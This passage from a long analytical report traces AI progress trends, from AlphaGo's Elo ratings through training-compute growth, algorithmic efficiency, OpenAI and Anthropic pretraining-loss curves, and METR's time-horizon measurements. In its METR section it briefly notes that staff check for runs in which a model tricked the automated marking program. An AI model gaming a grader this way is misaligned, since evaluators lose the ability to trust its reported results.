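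But the network was not yet the best Go player. It won only 11 per cent of its games against the program Pachi when Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move. The claim in the paper's summary that the network "matched" a leading search program refers to Pachi running 10,000. Maddison and colleagues then added a tree search to the network, and the combination won 87 per cent of its games against the network alone. That puts the combination about 325 Elo points above the network, compared with about 365 for Pachi at 100,000 simulations. Comparing the two through their results against the network is rough, but it suggests that DeepMind's published program was about level with the best public ones at the end of 2014.

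Researchers outside DeepMind were using the same approach. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014), from the University of Edinburgh, reported it that month. Their smaller network predicted 44 per cent of moves and also beat GnuGo consistently. An insider knew about the approach at most a few months before anyone who read new papers.

### AlphaGo

DeepMind then built AlphaGo, which combined tree search with two kinds of network. A policy network suggested moves worth considering, and a value network estimated who was winning, a judgement earlier programmers had found impossible to write down. The networks learned first from human games and then from games against themselves.

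AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015, but DeepMind did not announce it until 27 January 2016. An insider could have known three months before the public that a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a head start. This was the first time that had happened, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo*. The approximate ratings below come from a chart in DeepMind (2017).

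| Program | Elo rating | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 1,900 | A leading program before AlphaGo |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,100 | Beat Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,700 | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1, March 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,800 | Beat Ke Jie, ranked first in the world, May 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero | over 5,000 | Announced October 2017 |

Between October 2015 and October 2017, AlphaGo gained nearly 1,000 Elo points a year, so its odds of beating a fixed opponent doubled about every seven weeks. It improved fastest at the start, gaining 600 points in the five months before the Lee match and 1,100 in the fourteen months after it. AlphaGo Zero then beat the version that had played Ke Jie in 89 of 100 games, which corresponds to about 360 more points.

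No single exponential fits both this burst and the decades before it. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) found that Go programs took at least thirty years to get from human beginner level to superhuman play, which she dated to 2017. They covered the last part of that range, from strong amateur to world champion, in about three years.

### Hardware and effort

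How far AlphaGo departed from the trend depends on the baseline. Grace found that doubling a Go program's computing power added about 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels, and that hardware accounted for about half of all progress. If computing power doubles about every two years, hardware added roughly 50 points a year, and total progress was roughly 100. By this rough estimate, the 1,200-point gap between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo Fan equals twelve years of progress.

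That would be a very unusual jump. The research group AI Impacts looks for jumps worth at least ten years of earlier progress, and its *Historic trends in chess AI* reports none in the ratings of the best chess programs. The largest jump, in 2008, was worth four years.

Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, argued that much of AlphaGo's lead came from its hardware. The largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors (GPUs, chips that run neural networks quickly), far more than any earlier Go program had reported. The smallest used 48 processors and one GPU, fairly close to Crazy Stone's hardware, and was rated about 2,200. So about 900 points of the 1,200-point lead came with the extra hardware, a little over 100 for each doubling of the GPUs, which is in line with what Grace had found for older programs. The remaining 300 points equal about three years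 of progress at the old rate.

Even the smaller figure is uncertain. AlphaGo's smallest version had only two seconds per move in that test, which probably understates its strength. But by early 2016, Crazy Stone was no longer the right program to compare it with. One or two people at Facebook had built a neural-network program that improved by two or three amateur ranks within months, and a new version of the program Zen had briefly reached a still higher rank. Brundage also pointed to the size of AlphaGo's team, which had 15 to 20 people, including specialists in computer Go. Individuals, pairs or small university groups wrote most of its rivals.

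I find that these adjustments explain the jump

 without making it disappear. Google's willingness to spend was part of what was happening to Go, and a person close to DeepMind was well placed to know about it. Hardware during play also can't explain the later gains. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four of Google's specialised chips, against 48 for the version that beat Lee, though its training took an enormous amount of computing. It also did without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, set out to build a program that reaches superhuman skill starting from nothing, and theirs did so by playing only against itself.

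### What outsiders expected

After AlphaGo's first victory, people at DeepMind and elsewhere said that experts had thought such a win was a decade or more away. Coulom, who had built one of the world's strongest Go programs, guessed in spring 2014 that a machine would need perhaps ten more years to win without a head start, though he added that he disliked making predictions. AlphaGo did it in less than two years.

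Schaeffer and colleagues were more cautious that July. They expected programs to match the best humans eventually but gave no date. They wrote that progress had been slower over the past few years. They saw hope in adding a little knowledge of the game to the random simulations, and did not mention neural networks.

Other outsiders came much closer. Brundage reports that Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, extended the trend of playing strength in 2011 and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year too early by Brundage's count and two by Grace's. He was partly lucky, because progress then slowed, and extrapolating again in 2014 would probably have given a later date. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a form of poker, said superhuman play was at most five years away. At about the same time, a gathering of game researchers generally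 agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.

No proper survey of experts on Go exists from this period, so we can't say what most of them believed. But the disagreement makes sense, because Coulom spoke before the network papers and Bowling after them. The game researchers didn't know that Google was already making the effort they had in mind, so Musk's remark about direct exposure fits Go quite well.

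### Six slower records

In December 2013, anyone could consult a record that covered more than Go. Grace, working for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had collected measurements of progress in six areas of computing, one of which was chess and Go together.

| Area | Rate of progress | Hardware's part |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year | About half |
| Go | About one stone a year | About half |
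| Boolean satisfiability (can a logical formula be true?) | 5–15% a year | Not separated |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 digits a year | Unclear |
| Physics simulations | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
| Mixed integer programming (a kind of optimisation) | Speed doubled each year | None, on the same machines |
| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | Not separated |

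Grace estimated how much faster hardware alone would have improved performance and credited the rest to better algorithms. For chess, she could also compare programs directly. Two versions of Rybka, released several years apart, differed by about 200 points on equivalent hardware. Across the areas where she could make an estimate, better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware.

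Several of these records show exponential growth, but at very different rates. A satisfiability program that gets 10 per cent faster each year takes about seven years to double its speed, while optimisation programs doubled theirs in one year. Grace warned that people tend to publicise the areas that improve fastest, including optimisation, and that easily measured skills may improve faster than the ones we care about.

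The machine-learning results look the least like Musk's description. Programs that work out the grammar of sentences were about 90 per cent accurate in 1992 and 93.2 per cent in 2008. Even measured as odds, accuracy grew only about 3 per cent a year, compared with 50 per cent in the ImageNet contest. The tests differed between years, so the 3 per cent figure is rough, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Speech researchers also reported that error rates on conversational speech were levelling off at 20 to 50 per cent.

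These figures mostly predate the spread of deep learning. But Grace quoted an email from the neural-network researcher Yann LeCun calling AlexNet's victory the "defining moment" in computer vision, and she noted faster recent progress on some vision tasks. AI Impacts later added to its summary of the study a warning that machine learning had sped up since 2013. An average over past decades was a poor guide to the next few years, and someone inside DeepMind had better reason than most to suspect this.

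### From two games to AI in general

In 2014, the best argument for a claim about AI progress in general was that the new methods worked on many kinds of problems. Within about two years, similar networks had won image recognition contests, learned Atari games from the screen and begun to predict expert moves in Go. Kumaran and Hassabis called DQN the first demonstration of a "general purpose learning agent" and imagined asking a Google app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe.

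But only the learning method was general. DeepMind trained a separate network for each Atari game, so the network that mastered Breakout could not play Pong. AlphaGo was even more specialised. DeepMind's researchers designed it around Go and included some features written by hand. Brundage observed that simply applying DQN to Go and winning would have been a more telling result. DQN was also weakest at tasks that required long planning, which matters a great deal for systems meant to do most of a person's intellectual work.

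An observer of DeepMind could reasonably have concluded that computers would beat top Go players much sooner than Coulom thought, and that the same methods would spread to other problems. Neither conclusion gives a growth rate for AI as a whole. The Atari scores had no common unit, the Go networks had only just appeared, and AlphaGo's rapid improvement was still to come. Musk's confidence that general intelligence was advancing at a near-exponential pace went well beyond what these two projects could have shown him in November 2014.

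## Computing power, efficiency and falling loss

Points in Breakout and stones in Go have no common unit, but the programs that play them can be compared by the amount of arithmetic their training took. Researchers can count the additions and multiplications used to train a neural network, and they call the total its training compute. The count has a true zero, so "it doubles every year" has a fixed meaning. Of the quantities tracked since 2010, training compute has the strongest evidence of exponential growth. But compute is an input, and its growth doesn't show how much ability each extra operation adds.

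### OpenAI's count of 2018

The best-known estimate comes from *AI and compute* (2018) by OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. It reported that the compute in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Moore's law, the long-run trend of computer chips doubling in capacity about every two years, would have given a sevenfold rise.

The post's central chart and its notes, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, show how the researchers got there. Where a paper described its network fully, they counted the operations. For AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, they multiplied:

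*1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ operations*

The 2 is there because a multiply-add counts as two operations, and the 3 because learning from an image takes about three times as much computation as classifying it. Where a paper left out these details, the researchers multiplied the number of chips by their top speed and the training time, and assumed that the chips did useful work a third of the time. For AlexNet, which trained on two graphics cards for five or six days, this cruder method gives nearly the same total as counting operations.

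OpenAI aimed for its estimates to be accurate within a factor of two or three. That margin is wide for any one system but hardly affects the trend, because a 300,000-fold rise is about 18 doublings, and a threefold error at one end adds or removes fewer than two of them.

The choice of systems matters more. OpenAI picked well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time, so the chart describes the most compute-intensive experiments, not typical research. The same post lists important work that needed little compute, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models. Training the transformer took about 16 times as much compute as AlexNet, while AlphaGo Zero, from the same year, took 300,000 times as much as AlexNet. DeepMind's first Atari network came a year after AlexNet and took about 1/200 as much compute.

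With some work, an outsider could have estimated the trend when Musk wrote his email, because the AlexNet and VGG papers were both public. VGG, a large image network from 2014, took about 8.5 × 10¹⁸ operations to train, by OpenAI's count. That is 18 times AlexNet's total from two years earlier, or a doubling roughly every six months. However, two systems are weak evidence of a trend, and OpenAI did not publish its calculation until 2018.

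### How the rate changed

OpenAI later extended its data back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years until 2012, with little trace of the field's booms and busts. A more recent set of 57 systems, running to mid-2021, gives a doubling time of 6.2 months from 2012 on, nearly twice OpenAI's post-2012 figure. *Trends in AI*, a page the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, gives 5.2 months for leading language models since 2020, or fivefold growth a year, with a 90 per cent interval of four- to sixfold.

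The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The last two rows of the table show the growth from each of OpenAI's two end points to Grok 4, which came out in July 2025.

| Period | Systems | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–2012 | Well-known learning systems | 1.4× | about 2 years |
| 2012–2017 | AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero | 12× | 3.4 months |
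| 2012–mid-2021 | Larger dataset | 3.8× | 6.2 months |
| 2020–2026 | Leading language models | 5× | 5.2 months |
| 2012–2025 | AlexNet to Grok 4 | 5× | about 5 months |
| 2017–2025 | AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4 | 3× | about 8 months |

All of these are exponential growth rates, but they differ by a factor of four even for the period after 2012. Much of the disagreement comes from AlphaGo Zero, which used so much more computing power than other systems of its time that growth looks much faster in a series that ends with it than in one that starts with it. Epoch AI avoids the problem by counting only language models, whose largest training runs have grown about 10,000-fold since 2020.

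Compute in the largest training runs has doubled about every five months on average for thirteen years, and few quantities in economic history have grown so fast for so long. Growth came in a burst before 2018 and was slower just after it.

Most of the growth in training compute came from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year and that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023. Together, these rates imply 5.2-fold annual growth, almost exactly the growth in compute. OpenAI noted in 2018 that better chips explained only part of the trend, and that the main cause was researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

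Growth that depends on money has a limit that can be estimated. In 2018 the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, and the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on computer hardware. If compute had kept growing more than tenfold a year while chips improved by about half a year over year, a single run would have needed the whole trillion by around 2024. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) called the pace "astoundingly fast" and asked how long it could last, though it had more or less ended by then.

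The present growth in training compute faces limits. Epoch AI found that training runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that longer runs supplied about a third of the growth since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense because developers do better to wait for newer chips and methods. Training runs for leading systems should reach that length around 2027. Spending is still rising for now. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. But the total computing power of the world's new AI chips grows only 2.5 times a year. The top companies have grown faster than that by taking a larger share of the total, and Epoch AI expects their growth to slow once that share can't rise much further.

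### Doing the same with less

Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer operations. To measure this *algorithmic efficiency*, they fix a level of performance and track the least compute anyone has needed to reach it.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) tracks the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 a new network could do so with 44 times less compute, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Over the same years, Moore's law would have made reaching that accuracy 11 times cheaper. The gain came partly from networks that need fewer operations per image and partly from shorter training. The 44-fold figure also depends on how efficient AlexNet is assumed to have been. Its creators trained it for 90 passes through the photographs, but if they had used 62, the improvement would have been 30-fold.

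Later estimates are higher. Genewein and colleagues put the gain at about threefold a year. For image recognition they cite Hernandez and Brown and a 2022 paper by Erdil and Besiroglu. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain over seven years is only about 1.7-fold a year, so the threefold figure must come from the later paper. For language models they cite a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found similar or somewhat faster gains over a shorter period, with more uncertainty. The highest figure Genewein and colleagues cite, about sixfold a year, comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which another team led by Ho published in December 2025. That study used "benchmark stitching", which places models tested on different benchmarks on one scale, so it could compare the compute behind equally capable models across many benchmarks instead of one.

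These differences grow enormously when compounded. Over ten years, a gain of 1.7-fold a year comes to about 200-fold, threefold to 59,000-fold, and sixfold to 60 million-fold. The studies all describe exponential growth, but they disagree greatly about its rate.

One reason may be that the efficiency gain from a new method depends on the scale at which it is measured. Suppose an old method needs 20 times more compute for each further step down in error, and a new one needs only 10 times more. In a small experiment they perform equally well. One step further, the new method is twice as efficient, and after five steps it is 32 times as efficient, without any further invention. A researcher who compared them only in the small experiment would miss this gain. In 2025 Gundlach and colleagues raised this problem for the published estimates and attributed much of the measured gain to methods that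 improve efficiency only at large scale.

If they are right, it is misleading to multiply compute by efficiency as though the two were independent. Genewein and colleagues estimated that "effective" computing grows tenfold a year by multiplying 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more investment and 3 for better algorithms, then rounding down. Using the sixfold estimate for algorithms would double the result. But if part of the efficiency gain exists only because training runs grew, the product counts some progress twice, and algorithms would improve more slowly if the spending stopped.

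However, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Outsiders had assumed much more. Had the largest run kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ by November 2026, more than forty times Anthropic's figure. So at least one leading company kept improving its models without following the trend in compute per run, and the size of the largest training run, the cleanest exponential of the 2010s, has become a worse guide to the frontier. Compute still matters. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports Kaplan's explanation that experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning still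 consume vast amounts of it, and that it remains perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

### From compute to loss

The usual link between compute and ability is *pretraining loss*. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. That loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 1.39 for one quarter, and zero if the model was certain. The average over all tokens is the pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity.

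In 2020 Kaplan and several colleagues showed that this loss falls as a power of compute. A formula of this kind is a *scaling law*:

*L = a · C^(−α)*

Here *L* is the loss, *C* the compute, *a* a constant and *α* a small number. If *α* is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11 per cent.

| Compute | Loss, as a share of the start |
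|---|---|
| 1× | 100% |
| 10× | 89% |
| 100× | 79% |
| 1,000× | 71% |
| 1,000,000× | 50% |

Halving the loss takes a million times the compute. This is the core of a long-running argument that AI turns exponential inputs into modest outputs. François Chollet made a version of it in 2017, as did Neil Thompson and colleagues in 2020 and, more recently, the philosopher Toby Ord in *The Scaling Paradox*. Loss falls predictably as compute grows, which seems good for AI companies, but each improvement takes an enormous increase in compute. Once spending can no longer multiply every year, progress that depends on it must slow. Naam (2026) similarly argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that merely keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, though he still expects progress to be incredibly rapid by the standards of almost any other technology.

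The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't make the output linear. If compute grows fivefold every year, the loss falls by 7.7 per cent a year under the formula. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, the loss falls by 11 per cent a year and halves every six years. Both declines are exponential, though much slower than the growth in compute. The halving time of the loss is the doubling time of compute divided by *α*, which makes it twenty times as long in this example.

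But nobody can predict real text perfectly, so some loss will always remain. Only the part above that floor can keep shrinking by a steady percentage. Genewein and colleagues add that scaling laws have predicted well over limited ranges, but that simple versions sometimes break down.

### What a small fall can buy

The diminishing-returns argument is weaker when an 11 per cent fall in loss is judged by what the model can do afterwards. Loss is an average per token, so its effect compounds over a long answer. If loss falls by 0.15, the probability that the model gives to a particular correct passage of 100 tokens rises by a factor of e^15, or about three million. OpenAI's loss on computer code fell by about 0.15 between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-6.2 Astra in late 2026. The factor exaggerates the gain in ability, because a problem usually has many correct answers and a model needs to produce only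 one, but it shows why a change in the second decimal place can matter.

Experiments give some support for a link between loss and performance. When researchers train models of different sizes on different amounts of text, models with the same loss tend to do about equally well on later tests. On certain tasks, models do no better than guessing until their loss falls below a threshold. Averages over many benchmarks hide these thresholds and tend to rise smoothly as loss falls.

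In the boldest example, OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). That loss is only about one sixth lower than GPT-4's, which was about 0.91. The comparison is not quite fair, because the newer model also had far more training after pretraining.

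Neither side can predict from a model's loss what it will be able to do. When OpenAI published its figures, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values. OpenAI now expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. The range is specific, but "transformative capabilities" is so vague that it will be hard to tell whether the forecast came true. Small falls in loss have so far brought large gains in ability, but the scaling law alone is no basis for predicting whether the next fall will bring a larger gain, a smaller one or the same.

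### OpenAI's curve

Until November 2026, companies rarely disclosed the loss of their leading models. That month, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued that most methods in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He therefore considers loss key to understanding progress, and he proposed that developers use it to set shared safety limits. As a first step, he published OpenAI's loss figures.

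*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, for METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's internal code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. In percentage terms, the annual decline rose from roughly 2.5 per cent to nearly 20 per cent. No single exponential fits this record. Anyone who had extended the first line at the end of 2025 would have badly underestimated how much the loss would fall in 2026.

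In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) points out how flat the early part of the data is. GPT-5.2 was hardly better at raw prediction than GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier. He takes the data as further evidence that progress is accelerating.

gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and collected the accumulated gains at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model that arrived around March 2026, where the line bends, as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, the line is steep there because OpenAI was catching up, and it should flatten again.

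The numbers fit this account fairly well. From GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to GPT-6.2 Astra four years later, the loss fell from 0.99 to 0.761, an average of 6.4 per cent a year. The illustrative scaling law above gives a yearly fall of 7.7 per cent if compute grows fivefold each year, even without better algorithms. By that measure, OpenAI's loss fell unusually slowly in the early years and returned close to the expected path in 2026. This is only a plausibility check, because the exponent of 0.05 doesn't come from OpenAI's code sample. Catching up also can't explain everything if the decline continues. Another internal model had already reached 0.732 in November, and according to overfeed.news, OpenAI considers a similar "avalanche" of pretraining advances conceivable as soon as 2027.

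The measurements have weaknesses too. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for this, the newer model would look worse than it was and the early part of the curve would look too flat. The sample is small, as OpenAI admits, and consists entirely of code. Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts. Raschka mentions that developers adjust the share of code in the training data, and a model trained on more code will predict code better without necessarily predicting anything else better. Raschka also wishes for the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis, which OpenAI has not published. It would separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods.

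### Anthropic's curve

Two weeks later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) answered Pachocki with Anthropic's own figures, which 机器之心 lists model by model. Because the two companies use different data and units, readers can compare the shapes of their curves but not the heights.

| Date | Model | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Claude 1 | 0.313 |
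| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 |
| June 2024 to February 2025 | Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 0.250 |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 | 0.250 |
| August 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 0.248 |
| September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 0.243 |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 |
| November 2026 | Strongest internal model | 0.225 |

The date used for Fable 5.2 is 9 November, when Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*; 机器之心 places the release in September. The outlet also describes a sharp steepening in 2026, but for Anthropic's released models this is true only relative to the slower decline just before. Their loss fell at about 9 per cent a year until June 2024, 6 per cent until April 2026, and about 9 per cent after that, averaging 7 per cent over the whole period. This is much closer to a steady exponential decline than OpenAI's record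 is, and it makes a sudden industry-wide change in early 2026 less likely.

The pace looks different for Anthropic's internal models, whose loss fell from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November, or about 20 per cent a year. Three months is too short a period to establish a trend. The August model had nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2, which was released to the public three months later. Anthropic published no internal values for earlier years, so outsiders can't tell whether its unreleased models were always this far ahead.

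### What loss leaves out

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit. His main reason is that developers measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Loss therefore doesn't reflect gains from that stage. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

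| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's models gained 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while their loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. Kaplan, as quoted by Faisal, concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

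This also answers part of the diminishing-returns argument. Measured by loss, progress nearly stalled in 2024 and 2025, even as companies were learning to get much more out of models that predicted text no better than before. The scaling law describes pretraining, and when pretraining stalled, reinforcement learning took over, much as Ge and colleagues would expect. But reinforcement learning also takes compute, and these figures don't show that its returns will diminish any less.

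In 2026 the two measures diverged in the opposite direction. OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster, but the combined index did not speed up to match. On 5 December METR suggested that this might be because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR presents this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. Until somebody tests it, the date at which AI sped up depends on whether progress is measured by the index (around 2024) or by OpenAI's loss (2026).

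Kaplan also warns that loss would become a less reliable measure once a limit depended on it. A developer could change how training winds down, add a second training objective or test the model on oddly formatted text, and each would make the loss look worse without harming the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so these changes would cost the developer almost nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic measured most of the values in these two curves for their own research, before anyone had proposed such a limit, which is a reason to trust those values more than any the companies might publish under one.

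## Task length and combined benchmark scores since 2019

Pretraining loss leaves out whatever a model learns after pretraining, and most benchmarks become uninformative once the best scores approach 100 per cent. METR, the research organisation whose figures Ge and colleagues refitted, publishes a measure that avoids both problems. METR tests finished models and reports the results in hours of human work, which have a true zero and no upper limit. Its chart has probably convinced more people that AI is growing exponentially than any other record. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the New York Times compared the chart to Moore's law, and that the chart helped start the campaign to slow AI development.

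### How METR measures task length

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50 per cent. METR measures task length by timing people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as possible. The tasks range from looking up a fact to writing a function or building a complex program. About four people attempt a typical task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the task counts as 2 hours long. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human times for 29 per cent of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, and used an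 expert's figure instead.

Next, AI models attempt the same tasks. METR gives each model a set of tools and runs it six times on every task. A program marks each run as a success or a failure, and staff look for runs in which the model tricked the marking program. METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

*ln( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β · log₂ t*

Here *p* is the probability of success and *t* is the task's length in minutes, so the left side is the log-odds of success. The number *α* reflects how capable the model is, and *β* is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task gets twice as long. Take an invented model with *α* = 3.6 and *β* = 0.6:

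| Task length | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3.6 | 97% |
| 4 minutes | 2.4 | 92% |
| 16 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours 16 minutes | −1.2 | 23% |
| 17 hours | −2.4 | 8% |

The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the log-odds are zero. This happens when log₂ *t* equals *α*/*β*, which is 6 for this model, so the horizon is 64 minutes. A success rate of 80 per cent means odds of 4:1, or log-odds of 1.39. The model reaches these at about 13 minutes, so its 80 per cent horizon is a fifth of its 50 per cent horizon.

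Finally, METR takes the models that set a record when they were released, plots the logarithms of their horizons against their release dates, and fits a straight line. A good fit means the horizons grew exponentially. The method doesn't guarantee a good fit, because the release dates are not used until this last step.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so a model's chances on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR counts as a single task only work that nobody can easily split, such as debugging a system where each repair reveals a new fault. A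 thousand one-hour mathematics problems are therefore not a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could share them out.

### From seven months to under four

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR published the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They found that the 50 per cent horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. An exponential trend accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons, and it fitted much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. The researchers added that the pace might have picked up in 2024.

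GPT-2, which OpenAI released in February 2019, is the only model in the series from the 2010s. The next dates from May 2020. Working back from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at one doubling every seven months gives GPT-2 a task length of roughly two seconds. DeepMind's Atari and Go programs could not have attempted any of these tasks, so the measure cannot be calculated for November 2014. The series can show that AI later grew in the way Musk described, but not that it was already doing so when he wrote.

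METR revised the test in January 2026. According to *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table shows some of the horizons in minutes, with 95 per cent ranges in brackets.

| Model | Released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
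| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The new tasks lowered the older models' horizons and raised the newer ones', which makes the trend steeper. Since 2023, horizons had doubled every 165 days on the original tasks and every 131 days on the revised tasks. The models had not improved between the two measurements, so the difference comes almost entirely from the choice of tasks. METR agrees and attributes it to having had no rigid rule for selecting them. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) warns against treating the second version as independent confirmation of the first, because the two share 155 tasks and some of the same runs.

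*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the latest update, came out on 20 November 2026 and adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), and horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

| Published | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
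|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3× |
| January 2026 | 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 7× |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |
| November 2026 | recent models | about 3.6 months | 10× |

The original doubling time was seven months, but some news reports of the November update gave it as four, which makes the change look trivial. Four months is close to the later figure for the period since 2023. The update's figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days that METR found in January for the period since 2024. The update therefore continues the faster trend of recent years but does not show a further speed-up.

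Growth at each of these rates is exponential, but the doubling time fell from seven months to under four, so the horizon has not followed a single exponential. At the original seven-month doubling time, the horizon would have grown from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's level to six or seven hours by November 2026, rather than forty.

### One score from many benchmarks

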